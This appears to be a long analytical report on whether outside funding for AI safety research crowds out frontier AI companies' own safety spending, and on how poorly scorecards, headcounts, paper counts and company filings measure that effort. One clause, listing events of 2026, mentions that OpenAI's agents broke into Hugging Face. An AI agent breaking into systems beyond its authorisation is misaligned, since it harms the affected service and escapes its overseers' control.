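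FLI has rewarded survey answers from the start. In 2024 it lowered the transparency grade of companies that didn't engage with its survey by one step. If a step is 0.3 points, this lowered the overall grade by 0.05, slightly more than a full grade point on published research would raise it. Only xAI and Zhipu AI answered the detailed questions that year, and they received the two highest transparency grades, ahead of Anthropic. The survey wasn't the only reason for xAI's grade, since the company had also earned praise for supporting a California AI safety bill.

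A good whistleblowing policy could still help employees report a real danger, and survey answers give outsiders information they wouldn't otherwise have. But neither is research, and a company can raise its score with either one without spending more on research.

The clearest candidate for a change in company behaviour caused by a grade is Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy. FLI recommended publication in July 2025, Anthropic promised in time for the December edition to publish the policy soon, and it was public by the July 2026 edition. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, may also explain the change, because it requires companies to protect whistleblowers and give them an anonymous internal channel. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta received the same advice from FLI and probably face the same law, but none of them had published a full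 policy by June 2026, so something about Anthropic itself must have mattered too.

Anthropic's Governance grades didn't closely follow the policy's publication either. Anthropic had an A− in July 2025, before it published the policy. The grade then fell to B− and had recovered only to B after the policy came out.

xAI's safety framework is a weaker candidate. The company published a formal version in August 2025, a month after FLI told it to improve its draft. But it had released the draft in February, and it had promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so it may well have finished the document without FLI's advice.

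Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and pointed to the growing number that take part. That number rose from two of six companies in 2024 to five of eight in December 2025, but was still five, out of nine, in July 2026. Tegmark may be right about the internal discussions, but Axios gives no example of a decision that changed.

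Evidence also suggests that public grading doesn't prevent companies from retreating on safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Reviewers sharply criticised Anthropic for this, but its Safety Frameworks grade still rose from C+ to B− because they judged its framework the most detailed.

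### Why the grade is a poor proxy

None of these scorecards closely tracks how much effort companies put into safety. The FLI index includes some evidence about research, but combines it with so much else that the overall score can change a lot without any visible change in the research domain. SaferAI grades published frameworks and Stanford grades disclosure, and a company can raise both scores without hiring more safety researchers.

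The scores are also noisy, and companies can raise them easily, but their low sensitivity is a bigger problem. Suppose that halving a company's safety research would lower its score on the research indicator by a full grade point, and that smaller cuts would lower it proportionally less. A 5% cut would then lower the indicator by 0.1 points and the overall score by about 0.004. FLI rounds its scores to the nearest 0.01, so the cut might not show up even if the panel, the indicators and the standards all stayed the same.

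The evidence behind the grades is more useful for a crowding test than the grades. Each full FLI report includes the companies' survey answers and summaries of their policies, collected by a stated date. An analyst can compare those answers across editions without relying on the reviewers' weights, and can see when a company stops answering.

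## Company accounts and legally required disclosures

The most direct measure of a company's safety effort would be how much it spends on safety. Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares. The accounts are far more precise than any headcount or scorecard, but readers can't work out from them how much the company spends on safety.

### What accounting rules ask for

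US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development (R&D) cost for the year, but not to divide it by purpose. Spending on teaching a model to write code therefore goes into the same figure as spending on testing whether it deceives people.

At the largest companies, this total also covers research unrelated to frontier AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported R&D of $49.3 billion for 2024, including work on search, phones and self-driving cars. Meta reported $43.9 billion, including work on virtual-reality headsets. The $55 million response from the earlier example (r = −0.5) would be roughly 0.1% of either total. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its business combines AI with rockets and satellites.

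For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, a new US rule will require listed companies to show how much of each main expense line went on items such as employee pay and depreciation. Outsiders will then see what a company's researchers cost in total, but not what they worked on.

British law comes closer to what a crowding test needs. Larger companies must report their average number of employees by category, and DeepMind's British subsidiary files accounts under this law. But the directors choose the categories and don't have to include safety.

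In the United States, companies that have not sold shares to the public need not publish accounts. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited 2025 figures became public only because the writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. The figures show costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, but invoices for computing don't record whether the customer used it for safety.

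### What Anthropic's filing contains

A company must file a registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares in the United States. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, but it does not require any particular level of spending.

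Anthropic's accounts list computing costs separately. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Anthropic's breakdown of this cost by use shows that most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). R&D therefore used more than $4.5 billion of computing in six months, including an unspecified amount for safety research.

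Press coverage of Anthropic's IPO filing has focused on revenue, computing and control of the company, and has not reported a safety budget. The filing probably doesn't contain one, because reporters were looking for surprises and a safety budget would have been one. Total headcount is easier to find. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee, which can be calculated from total headcount without a breakdown by team.

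The risk section makes up about 30% of Anthropic's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). In an amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. Following those rules could be expensive, but the warning includes no cost estimate.

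In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, a share offering encourages a company to play down its safety spending, the opposite of what scorecards encourage. Investors may see that spending as money lost, while a regulator or reviewer may see it as a merit. A company could define safety narrowly for investors and broadly for regulators and reviewers without stating anything false.

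### Why exact figures can still mislead

Even a total that a company reports under securities law depends on what the reader includes, as with Anthropic's future commitments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses the October filing, as do two other writers, while *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) uses the amended filing.

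| Source | Filing | Total commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Forlini | October | $542–567 billion |
| Fried | October | almost $650 billion |
| Mowshowitz | October | roughly $800 billion |
| Rijo | November | $895.4 billion |

Forlini separately lists up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for data centres. Adding both to the lower figures gives about $790–810 billion, so these two items probably explain most of the gap with Mowshowitz. A safety total would leave more room for disagreement than these commitments, which rest on signed contracts, because it would depend on judgements about what thousands of people and chips were doing.

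Changes in computing prices also add noise to spending figures. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing under its long-term deals. If the short-term price were 50% higher, moving a safety team from long-term to short-term computing would raise the cost of supplying it by 50%, even if the team ran the same experiments.

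The same quarter included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the company spread that charge evenly over its staff, and 4% of them worked on safety, the safety budget would rise by $80 million without any extra research. That is more than the $55 million response a test would need to detect. Pay in shares can cause similar jumps. Many private companies promise employees shares that become theirs only after the company is listed, and accounting rules can then require the company to record several years of that pay in one quarter.

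Like the OpenAI Foundation's grants, the donations make it harder to separate company money from outside money. If a tenth of the $2.0 billion went to AI safety charities, that $200 million would exceed Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for technical safety in the strict sense.

### What the law requires

Several recent laws require frontier companies to disclose something about safety, but they mostly concern procedures and accidents.

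| Rule | What the company publishes | What only officials or shareholders receive | Duty on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | safety framework; a report with each new model | incident reports; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | none |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | safety framework | incident reports | none |
| EU code of practice | summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed | full framework and model reports | must give those responsible enough staff, money and computing |
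| Delaware law on public benefit corporations | nothing | a statement at least every two years | none |

SB 53 could make a spending promise enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million. If OpenAI had written its 2023 compute pledge into such a framework, California's attorney general could have asked whether the company was keeping it. The risk of a fine also gives developers a good reason to leave percentages out of their frameworks.

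The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the four that deals with resources directly. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety chapter, signatories commit to having their management oversee the resources given to the people responsible for severe risks, including staff, money, computing and access to information. A crowding test needs almost exactly this quantity, but the standard is that resources be "appropriate", and companies don't have to publish an amount. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

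European officials can ask a company for information it doesn't publish, which could include its safety budget. They would have to protect the company's trade secrets, so an outside analyst might never see the figure. But a regulator that collected the same figures from every company each year could test for crowding effects itself or publish an industry total.

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. If the auditors test a company against its own safety framework, they will check spending only where the framework mentions it. They might well ask whether a safety team has enough people to do what the company promised, but the answer could be a yes or no rather than a number. The same limit applies to any bill in Congress that would send evaluators into companies without also requiring the companies to disclose a budget. Congress has not yet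 passed a law on frontier AI, so companies have no federal duty to report safety spending or staff.

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation's board to choose standards for measuring its progress and give shareholders a statement of facts based on them. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. A crowding test needs a measure of effort, though the complaint is fair for someone who wants to know whether the public is safer. Anthropic's board could adopt annual safety spending as one of its standards without a change in the law. After the share sale, anyone who bought a share would be entitled to the statement.

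### What happens when a category earns a reward

China is a well-studied example of how companies respond when a spending category brings a benefit. Its government cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for firms that qualified as high-technology companies. One condition was that R&D reach a minimum share of sales, 3% for large firms and higher for small ones.

A firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and R&D of 7.5 million (2.5% of sales) would need another 1.5 million yuan of R&D to qualify, which would save it about 3 million in tax. It could hire researchers, or it could record 1.5 million yuan of existing office costs as research and save the same tax without spending more.

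Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to separate real increases in R&D from relabelled costs. Many firms reported R&D just above the threshold for the tax cut and unusually few reported it just below, so the tax cut clearly affected what they reported. Other administrative costs dropped suddenly at the same threshold, as one would expect if firms had moved some of them into R&D. The economists fitted a model of firms' choices to these patterns and estimated that relabelled costs made up 24.2% of reported R&D, though much of the increase in reported R&D was real research.

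Relabelling would distort a crowding test most in the year a reward for safety spending began. Suppose a company truthfully reports $300 million of safety spending. The next year, a government starts to favour companies with large safety budgets when it awards contracts, and the company reports $400 million. If 24% of that is relabelled from other spending, its real safety spending is $304 million. If outside research grew by $200 million that year, and the company would have spent $300 million again without that growth, the reported figures give r = +0.5 when the true value is +0.02.

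The Chinese share can't be applied directly to AI companies. Relabelling as safety could be more common, because R&D has a longer-established definition than AI safety does, and tax officials could reject a false research claim and demand the unpaid tax. It could also be rarer if the safety figure brought no tax cut or contract and only researchers paid attention to it.

Such a category can be very broad. In 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, announced that it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. Much of that work was moderating posts, so an analyst who compared these figures with a count of alignment researchers would wrongly conclude that Facebook was by far the world's largest investor in AI safety.

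### A disclosure that would be usable

A crowding test would require a company to publish a table every year as a note to its audited accounts, with a written definition for each category, rather than a single line called "safety".

| What to report | Error it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Separate lines for alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, product safeguards and security | A rise in content filtering hides a cut in research |
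| A line for all other research, so that the table adds up to the company's total | Costs move into safety without a visible fall elsewhere |
| Staff in FTEs and computing in a standard unit, as well as dollars | Higher pay or chip prices look like more work |
| Share-based pay and donation charges on their own lines | A listing or a donation scheme looks like a larger safety budget |
| Work paid for by outside grants on its own line | A foundation's money looks like the company's |
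| At least three past years, recalculated whenever a definition changes | A new definition looks like growth |

The line for all other research serves the same purpose as the administrative costs in the Chinese study. If a company moved $100 million of product work into the safety line, another line would have to fall by $100 million, and readers could ask why.

The auditor would need instructions to apply a much lower error limit than usual to the safety table. Auditors normally look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that size at 0.5% to 1% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so even 0.5% would allow an error of about $166 million, three times the response in the example. The table would also have to cover a full year, because the quarterly figures in filings like Anthropic's are usually unaudited.

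### Secrecy and definitions

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some of this private. In its filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and compete with it, may learn about its computing needs and use that in their own strategies. A detailed table could add to what they know. For example, a jump in tests for dangerous abilities might reveal that a new model was nearly ready.

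This supports publishing only annual totals in broad categories, some months late. It is a weak reason to avoid disclosing anything at all, since Anthropic has already published its total computing cost and the part that went to research. Suppliers also see much of a company's computing use through its orders.

Companies may worry more about lawsuits. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and a safety budget that fell shortly before an accident would be useful evidence for anyone suing. To avoid this, a company might define safety spending narrowly enough to ensure that the reported figure never fell.

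The objection about definitions is harder to answer because some work serves both safety and the product. Companies could report such work on a separate line rather than guess how to divide it. That line might be the largest in the table, but analysts could then calculate r with and without it. Companies already make estimates of this kind. Anthropic, for example, has divided its computing between research and customers.

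### Whether money is a better proxy today

Published accounts track the total cost of research well, but they barely track safety effort. The main source of noise is growth in other spending. Anthropic's computing cost rose by $6.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Even if the whole $55 million response fell on Anthropic, half a year's share would be $27.5 million, or 0.4% of that rise.

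The totals are hard to game because misleading investors can bring lawsuits and penalties. A voluntary safety line would be much easier to inflate, at least until an auditor had a written definition to check it against. Outside research grants that pay for work inside the company could also distort it. If companies published the table above for several years, spending would probably become the best proxy. Anthropic has been approved to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and will have to publish quarterly accounts once listed. OpenAI's share offering is expected in 2027, so the SEC or the companies' investors could ask both companies for the same table from the start.

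## How large a response would have to be before it showed

A noisy proxy can still reveal a crowding effect if the effect is large enough or there is enough data. How large the effect has to be depends partly on the kind of error in the data, because some errors only make the estimate of r less precise, while others bias it.

### Effort plus error

Suppose an analyst has converted a proxy such as headcount into dollars. For one company in one year, a simple model is:

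proxy = effort + error

effort = company level + common trend + r × outside research

In symbols:

M = E + e

E = a + c + rX

The company level, a, differs between companies but stays the same from year to year. The common trend, c, is whatever affects all the companies together in a given year, such as a new law or a boom in AI investment. X is the amount of outside research. Here r is one company's response to a dollar of outside research, and the sum of all companies' responses is the industry's r. The error, e, is everything that changes the proxy without changing effort.

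Combining the two equations gives M = a + c + rX + e. The analyst sees M and some estimate of X, and infers r from how the two move together.

If e is random, it makes r harder to detect but doesn't bias the estimate. Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* that random error in the outcome of an ordinary regression only makes the estimate less precise. If a counter finds 20 people too many in some years and 20 too few in others, for reasons unrelated to outside funding, the estimates of r will scatter widely around the true value.

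This isn't true when the outcome is yes or no, as in many news stories about safety teams. Suppose 20% of companies would cut their safety teams without extra outside funding, and 50% would with it. Suppose also that reporters miss a fifth of the real cuts and mistake a reorganisation for a cut at a fifth of the companies that made none. They will report cuts at 32% of companies without the extra funding and 50% with it, so the effect will appear to be 18 percentage points instead of 30. Hausman shows that an analyst can correct for this by estimating the two error rates along with the effect, if the rates add up to less than 100%.

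Error in X does more harm, because even random error there shrinks the estimate towards zero. In a large sample:

estimated r = true r × S ÷ (S + N)

If the error in measuring outside research has the same variance as the true amount of research, a true r of −0.5 will look like −0.25. This matters because outside funding is hard to measure. Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 depends heavily on what one includes, and its grants may pay for research in later years.

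An analyst can bound the shrinkage by also running the regression backwards, with X as the outcome, and inverting the result. If the errors are random, the true r lies between the two estimates. The ratio of the smaller to the larger equals R², the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for. Hausman notes that R² is often about 0.3 in data that compare many units at one time. With an R² of 0.3, a forward estimate of −0.25 would mean only that r was between −0.25 and −0.83.

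A crowding test has to compare changes over time, which shrinks the estimated effect further. *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* points out that measurement error matters more once an analyst removes the fixed differences between units. Suppose that, across a set of research fields, true outside funding has a variance of 100 and each year's measurement error has a variance of 10. The estimated effect would be 100 ÷ 110, or 91%, of the true effect. Funding in a field changes slowly, so the variance of its true yearly change might be only 10. The measured change also includes the errors from both years, which have a combined variance of 20. An estimate based on yearly changes would therefore be 10 ÷ 30, or a third, of the true effect.

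### Contamination

Both of these results assume that the errors have nothing to do with outside research. If outside research moves the proxy directly, part of the error rises and falls with X:

e = kX + random error

The estimate then converges to r + k instead of r. If r is −0.5 and k is +0.5, even an analyst with unlimited data will conclude that companies don't respond.

Joint papers are the clearest source of a positive k. Anthropic runs a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with company researchers. The company wrote in a job advertisement for the programme that "Anthropic Fellows and similar programs" had recently led to most of its alignment science team's papers and new hires. It says that more than 200 people have been fellows since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. Anthropic pays for the programme, including about $15,000 of computing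 per fellow each month, so its fellows' papers reflect company safety effort, even though a headcount of employees would not include the fellows.

Papers from outside programmes can raise a company's count with little effort from the company. The Future of Life Institute lists staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as mentors at MATS. If a foundation pays for 50 more places there, more papers will carry a company mentor's name, though the mentor's hours may be a small part of each paper's cost. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers a year, including four by scholars whom a foundation supports. Doubling that support could raise the count to 24, a 20% increase, while the company contributes only some more of its mentors' time.

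Staff who move between outside groups and companies usually bias the estimate in the other direction. Over 35% of the fellows in Anthropic's past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety, and companies also recruit from outside research groups. If an analyst measures both sides by headcount, a company that hires ten researchers from those groups gains ten while the outside loses ten. The resulting ratio of −1 looks like full crowding out, even though the company's hiring caused the change, not outside funding. Measuring outside research in dollars avoids this but leaves a smaller bias the other way, because an analyst will more easily recognise a new employee as a safety researcher if they were already known for safety work than if they came from an ordinary engineering job.

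Company grants are hard to classify as either company spending or outside funding. The UK AI Security Institute presents the Alignment Project's money as a single total, which includes OpenAI's $7.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant, so a database of donations could easily list it under a charity's name. OpenAI says the grant pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the fund's average of £450,000 per project, it would cover about 12 projects, and the people working on them would not appear in a count of OpenAI's staff.

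How much this matters depends on where OpenAI found the money and how an analyst records it. Suppose other funders added $30 million in the same year, and their funding prompted OpenAI's grant.

| Where the $7.5 million came from | Where the analyst records it | True r | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|
| new spending | outside research only | +0.25 | 0 |
| new spending | both sides | +0.25 | +0.20 |
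| OpenAI's own safety team | outside research only | 0 | −0.20 |
| OpenAI's own safety team | both sides | 0 | 0 |

Recording the grant only as outside research biases r downward in both cases. Recording it as both company spending and outside research seems harmless in these cases, but in a year when no other funder changed its giving, a new $7.5 million grant would by itself produce a measured r of +1.

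A scorecard's design can contaminate its scores. The Future of Life Institute counts mentoring at MATS when it rates companies' support for outside research, so a foundation that expands MATS also gives companies a chance to score better. The institute cites the OpenAI grant under the same indicator and again as evidence of the company's strategy for extreme risks, so one payment can raise two of the four indicators in that domain. The evidence for outside support also includes credits of up to $1,000 for researchers who use OpenAI's models. The grant cost the company 7,500 times as much as one of those awards, but reviewers see both under the same heading and give a letter grade.

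| Source of contamination | Effect on the estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Outside money pays for papers with company co-authors | too high; can hide crowding out |
| Staff move between sides, with headcount as the measure of both | too low; can imitate crowding out |
| A company grant appears only as outside research | too low |
| A new company grant appears on both sides | usually too high |
| An index rewards support for outside research | too high |

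These biases could cancel out, but nobody has measured any of them, so there is no reason to expect it.

### When everything rises in the same year

Even a perfect proxy would not separate companies' response to outside funding from the common trend if that funding reaches every company alike. X is then the same for all of them in a given year, and the analyst sees only the sum c + rX. Raising r by 0.5 and lowering each year's trend, c, by 0.5X leaves that sum unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. The accounts in the earlier example of a company with record safety spending likewise fitted both r = −0.5 and r = +0.5.

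The year 2026 is an extreme case because any of several events could have changed safety budgets at all the leading companies. Coefficient Giving expected its grants to pass $1 billion, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and several states were writing or enforcing AI laws.

Economists often remove a common trend by subtracting each year's average across companies. This also removes the response to outside funding if all the companies responded alike. Assuming that the trend follows a smooth curve doesn't help much either, because Coefficient Giving's broad totals cover only three years, 2024 to 2026. A parabola can fit the companies' spending in those three years exactly, which leaves no variation to attribute to outside funding.

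Studying more companies doesn't help, because they all share the trend. Suppose events like those of 2026 typically push all safety budgets up or down together by about 10%. Even with perfect data on a hundred companies, an analyst could reliably distinguish a response from such a push only if it were a fall of at least roughly 24% or a rise of at least roughly 32%. The next three calculations treat the trend as known, so they understate how large a response would have to be.

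### What it takes to detect an effect

*Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest true effect that has a stated chance, usually 80%, of producing a statistically significant estimate. An estimate is significant here if one at least that far from zero would turn up at most 5% of the time if there were no effect.

The minimum detectable effect depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, chance would make half of the estimates too small to be significant. For 80% of them to be significant, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

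Bloom prefers a one-sided test, which lowers the figure to about 2.5. That makes sense for a job-training programme, which should be changed or closed whether it lowers earnings or does nothing. It makes less sense for crowding, because r could have either sign and a funder would act differently in each case.

MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that a study can still detect effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect, but with a lower probability.

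### Ten papers against twenty-one

If papers appeared independently of one another at a steady average rate, the yearly count would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so a company that averages 10 safety papers a year would typically publish between about 7 and 13.

To compare two yearly counts, an analyst can divide their difference by the square root of their sum and check whether the result exceeds 1.96. A rise from 10 to 20 gives 10 ÷ √30 = 1.83, which falls short, while a rise from 10 to 21 gives 11 ÷ √31 = 1.98. A company that starts at 10 therefore has to more than double its output, or cut it to two, before the change is distinguishable from chance.

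That test relies on an approximation. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) traces an exact test back to 1940. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, each paper is equally likely to fall in either year. With ten papers in one year and 22 in the next, a split at least this uneven would then have a probability of 5.01%, just over the 5% limit, so the second year would need 23 papers for the increase to be significant. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found that the exact test is too conservative, and they offer one that needs less data, but the choice makes little difference here. In one of their examples, counts of two and six are not significantly different under either test, even though the number tripled.

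The Future of Life Institute's paper counts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include six changes between consecutive full years from 2023 to 2025. Only OpenAI's rise from two papers to 12 is statistically significant. Anthropic's count rose from 11 to 20, but a rise or fall at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

These thresholds apply to observed counts. A company's underlying rate would have to rise from ten papers a year to about 26 for an analyst to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result. Combining the three companies' counts makes smaller relative changes detectable. Together they had 38 papers in 2025, and a comparison with another year could usually detect a fall of about 54%, to 17 or 18 papers.

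Papers don't appear independently, since one project may produce several and conferences set common deadlines. If papers always came in pairs, a count of ten would have to rise to about 27, instead of 21, for the increase to be statistically significant.

### Three companies and a 25% error

For headcount, suppose one person counts the safety staff at three companies in two years, with a random error of 25% each time. If a company had 200 safety staff, the count would fall between about 156 and 257 two-thirds of the time. This is an optimistic assumption, because counts from different sources have differed by a factor of more than ten.

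The calculation uses logarithms, because the errors are percentages. Each company's change contains the errors of two years, which multiplies the error by √2. Averaging over three companies divides it by √3. The minimum detectable effect is:

2.8 × 0.25 × √2 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.57

Converted back from logarithms, this is a rise of about 77% or a fall of about 44%. The general formula in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the same result with three observations per year.

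| Random error in each count | Smallest detectable fall | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 26% |
| 25% | 44% | 77% |
| 50% | 68% | 214% |

The multiplier of 2.8 is also too low for so few companies. *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research* (Bloom, 2006) notes that it holds only when a study has more than about 20 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations left for estimating the noise. Three company changes leave only two degrees of freedom. If the analyst has to estimate the error from those changes alone, the multiplier nearly doubles to about 5.4, and safety staff would have to triple or fall by two-thirds for the response to show.

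A comparison group would control for the common trend, but it would make a fall harder to detect. Suppose outside funding affected only one of the three companies and the other two showed what would have happened without it. Even with the multiplier of 2.8, the smallest detectable fall would grow from 44% to 70%, because the result would depend heavily on the two counts for a single company.

There are better ways to gain precision. If the counter makes mostly the same mistakes every year, for example by always missing engineers who don't publish, those mistakes cancel out when two years are compared. If the errors in the two years have a correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable fall is 23% instead of 44%. Covering all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, with independent errors, would lower it from 44% to 28%, but several of those companies do so little visible safety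 research that they have hardly any to cut.

### Full crowding out as a fall of 8%

Suppose the companies together spend $500 million a year on safety, which would be plausible if they employed about 370 safety staff at $1 million each and spent the rest on computing, and that outside research grows by $40 million. If r is −1, company spending falls by $40 million, or 8%. If r is −0.5, company spending falls by 4%.

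With a 25% error in headcounts, the 8% fall would produce a statistically significant result about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no effect. About one in eight of those significant results would have the wrong sign and suggest crowding in. The rest would overstate the fall at least fourfold, because only an estimated fall of 33% or more would be significant.

To detect an 8% fall reliably, an analyst would need a headcount error below 4%, or seven people in a team of 200. Alternatively, the analyst could average 47 years of counts from before the increase in outside funding and 47 years from after it. Detecting the same fall in publications would require the companies together to produce about 2,250 safety papers a year instead of 38.

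Contamination could also make the paper count rise when company effort falls. At 38 papers a year, an 8% cut in effort removes about three papers. If the same $40 million paid for four more papers with company co-authors, the count would rise by one in a year of full crowding out.

The size of the response needed depends heavily on the assumed amounts. The table gives the smallest crowding-out response that would cause a 44% fall, which is the smallest fall that would reliably show in the headcounts. The second column uses the actual rise in Coefficient Giving's strict technical grants between 2024 and 2025. The third uses the approximate rise in its broader total if that total reaches $1 billion in 2026.

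| Company safety spending | Outside research up $40 million | Up $111 million | Up $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | −2.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| $500 million | −5.4 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| $1 billion | −10.9 | −3.9 | −0.7 |
| $2 billion | −21.8 | −7.8 | −1.3 |

A response of −5.4 would mean that each outside dollar made companies cut $5.40 of their own spending. None of the arguments for crowding out implies anything close to that, and studies of other industries have found far smaller responses.

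The last column is more encouraging. If companies spend $500 million and outside research really grew by $650 million, full crowding out would be impossible, since companies can't cut more than they spend. A response of −0.5 would remove $325 million, or 65% of their spending, and even a mediocre headcount should detect a fall that large. An analyst who saw no such fall could rule out strong crowding out, but only if the outside money had reached researchers in time to affect the companies and the analyst knew how much the companies' safety spending would have grown without that money. Money committed late in 2026 could not arrive in time.

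The second condition is hard to meet at companies growing this fast. OpenAI reportedly planned to increase its total staff by 78% in 2026. If safety spending across the companies grew at that rate, it would go from $500 million to $890 million. Full crowding out of $40 million would reduce that to $850 million, a rise of 70% instead of 78%. An analyst would therefore have to know the growth rate without outside funding to within a few percentage points, because an error of ten points would amount to $50 million, more than the whole effect.

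A finding of "no significant response" from the present data would mean very little. If headcounts showed no change beyond the expected trend, a 25% error would give a 95% confidence interval (the range of true changes the result doesn't rule out) from a 33% fall to a 49% rise. With $500 million of company spending and a $40 million increase in outside spending, that interval covers values of r from about −4 to +6. MDRC recommends reporting such an interval alongside the minimum detectable effect, which would at least keep readers from mistaking a weak test for evidence that companies don't respond.

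### The proxies side by side

The same method gives rough figures for the other proxies. If the small changes in the three leading companies' scores between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index are noise, the average score would have to move by about 0.07 to stand out from it. If halving the companies' safety research lost them a full grade point on published research, as assumed earlier, the average would fall by only about 0.04.

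An audited compute share would do much better, if companies published one. Rounding a 5% share to the nearest whole per cent typically adds an error of about 6% of safety compute. With shares from three companies, an analyst could then detect a fall of about 12%, or about 1% if the shares were rounded to a tenth of a per cent. This assumes that the definition of safety stays fixed and that the number of users doesn't affect the compute total. If the companies' accounts included an audited line for safety with a 2% error, an analyst could detect a fall of 4.5%.

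The figures in the table below compare two years at three companies and assume the common trend is known. The last column also assumes company spending of $500 million and a $40 million rise in outside research.

| Proxy | Noise | Gaming | Contamination | Smallest visible fall in effort | Response needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount by one counter | high; reorganisations and missed staff | easy, by changing job titles | fellows; staff who change sides | 44% | −5.4 |
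| Safety papers | high; small counts and publication rules | easy, by splitting papers | strong, through joint papers | 54% | −6.7 |
| Compute pledges | unknown, since companies report no results | easy without an audit | outside grants for computing | none | – |
| Audited compute share (none exists) | moderate; grows with users and agents | harder, but mixed training runs remain | outside grants for computing | 12% | −1.5 |
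| Safety index score | high for this purpose; panel and indicators change | easy, by answering surveys and publishing policies | part of the design | over 50% | beyond −6 |
| Company accounts today | very high; other spending swamps safety | hard | slight | none | – |
| Audited safety line (none exists) | low if definitions stay fixed | possible, by relabelling costs | slight if grants have their own line | 4.5% | −0.6 |

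## Study designs that could reveal a response

An analyst using today's measures would probably miss even full crowding out. Better proxies would help, and so would a comparison with a company, topic or year that shows what would have happened without the extra outside money. Economists who study ordinary industrial research have looked for such comparisons since the 1950s, and several of their methods could carry over to AI.

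### Subsidies paid to firms

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results on whether public research money displaces company money. In 11 of them, firms on balance cut their own research.

| What the study compared | Results | Results showing crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, or parts of firms | 19 | 9 |
| Industries or whole countries | 14 | 2 |

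The industry-level results may look better for reasons unrelated to any response by companies. A scientific breakthrough can attract public and private money to the same industry, so both rise even if neither affects the other. More public money also bids up researchers' pay, which raises company spending. David and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern comes from these causes rather than from firms building on public work.

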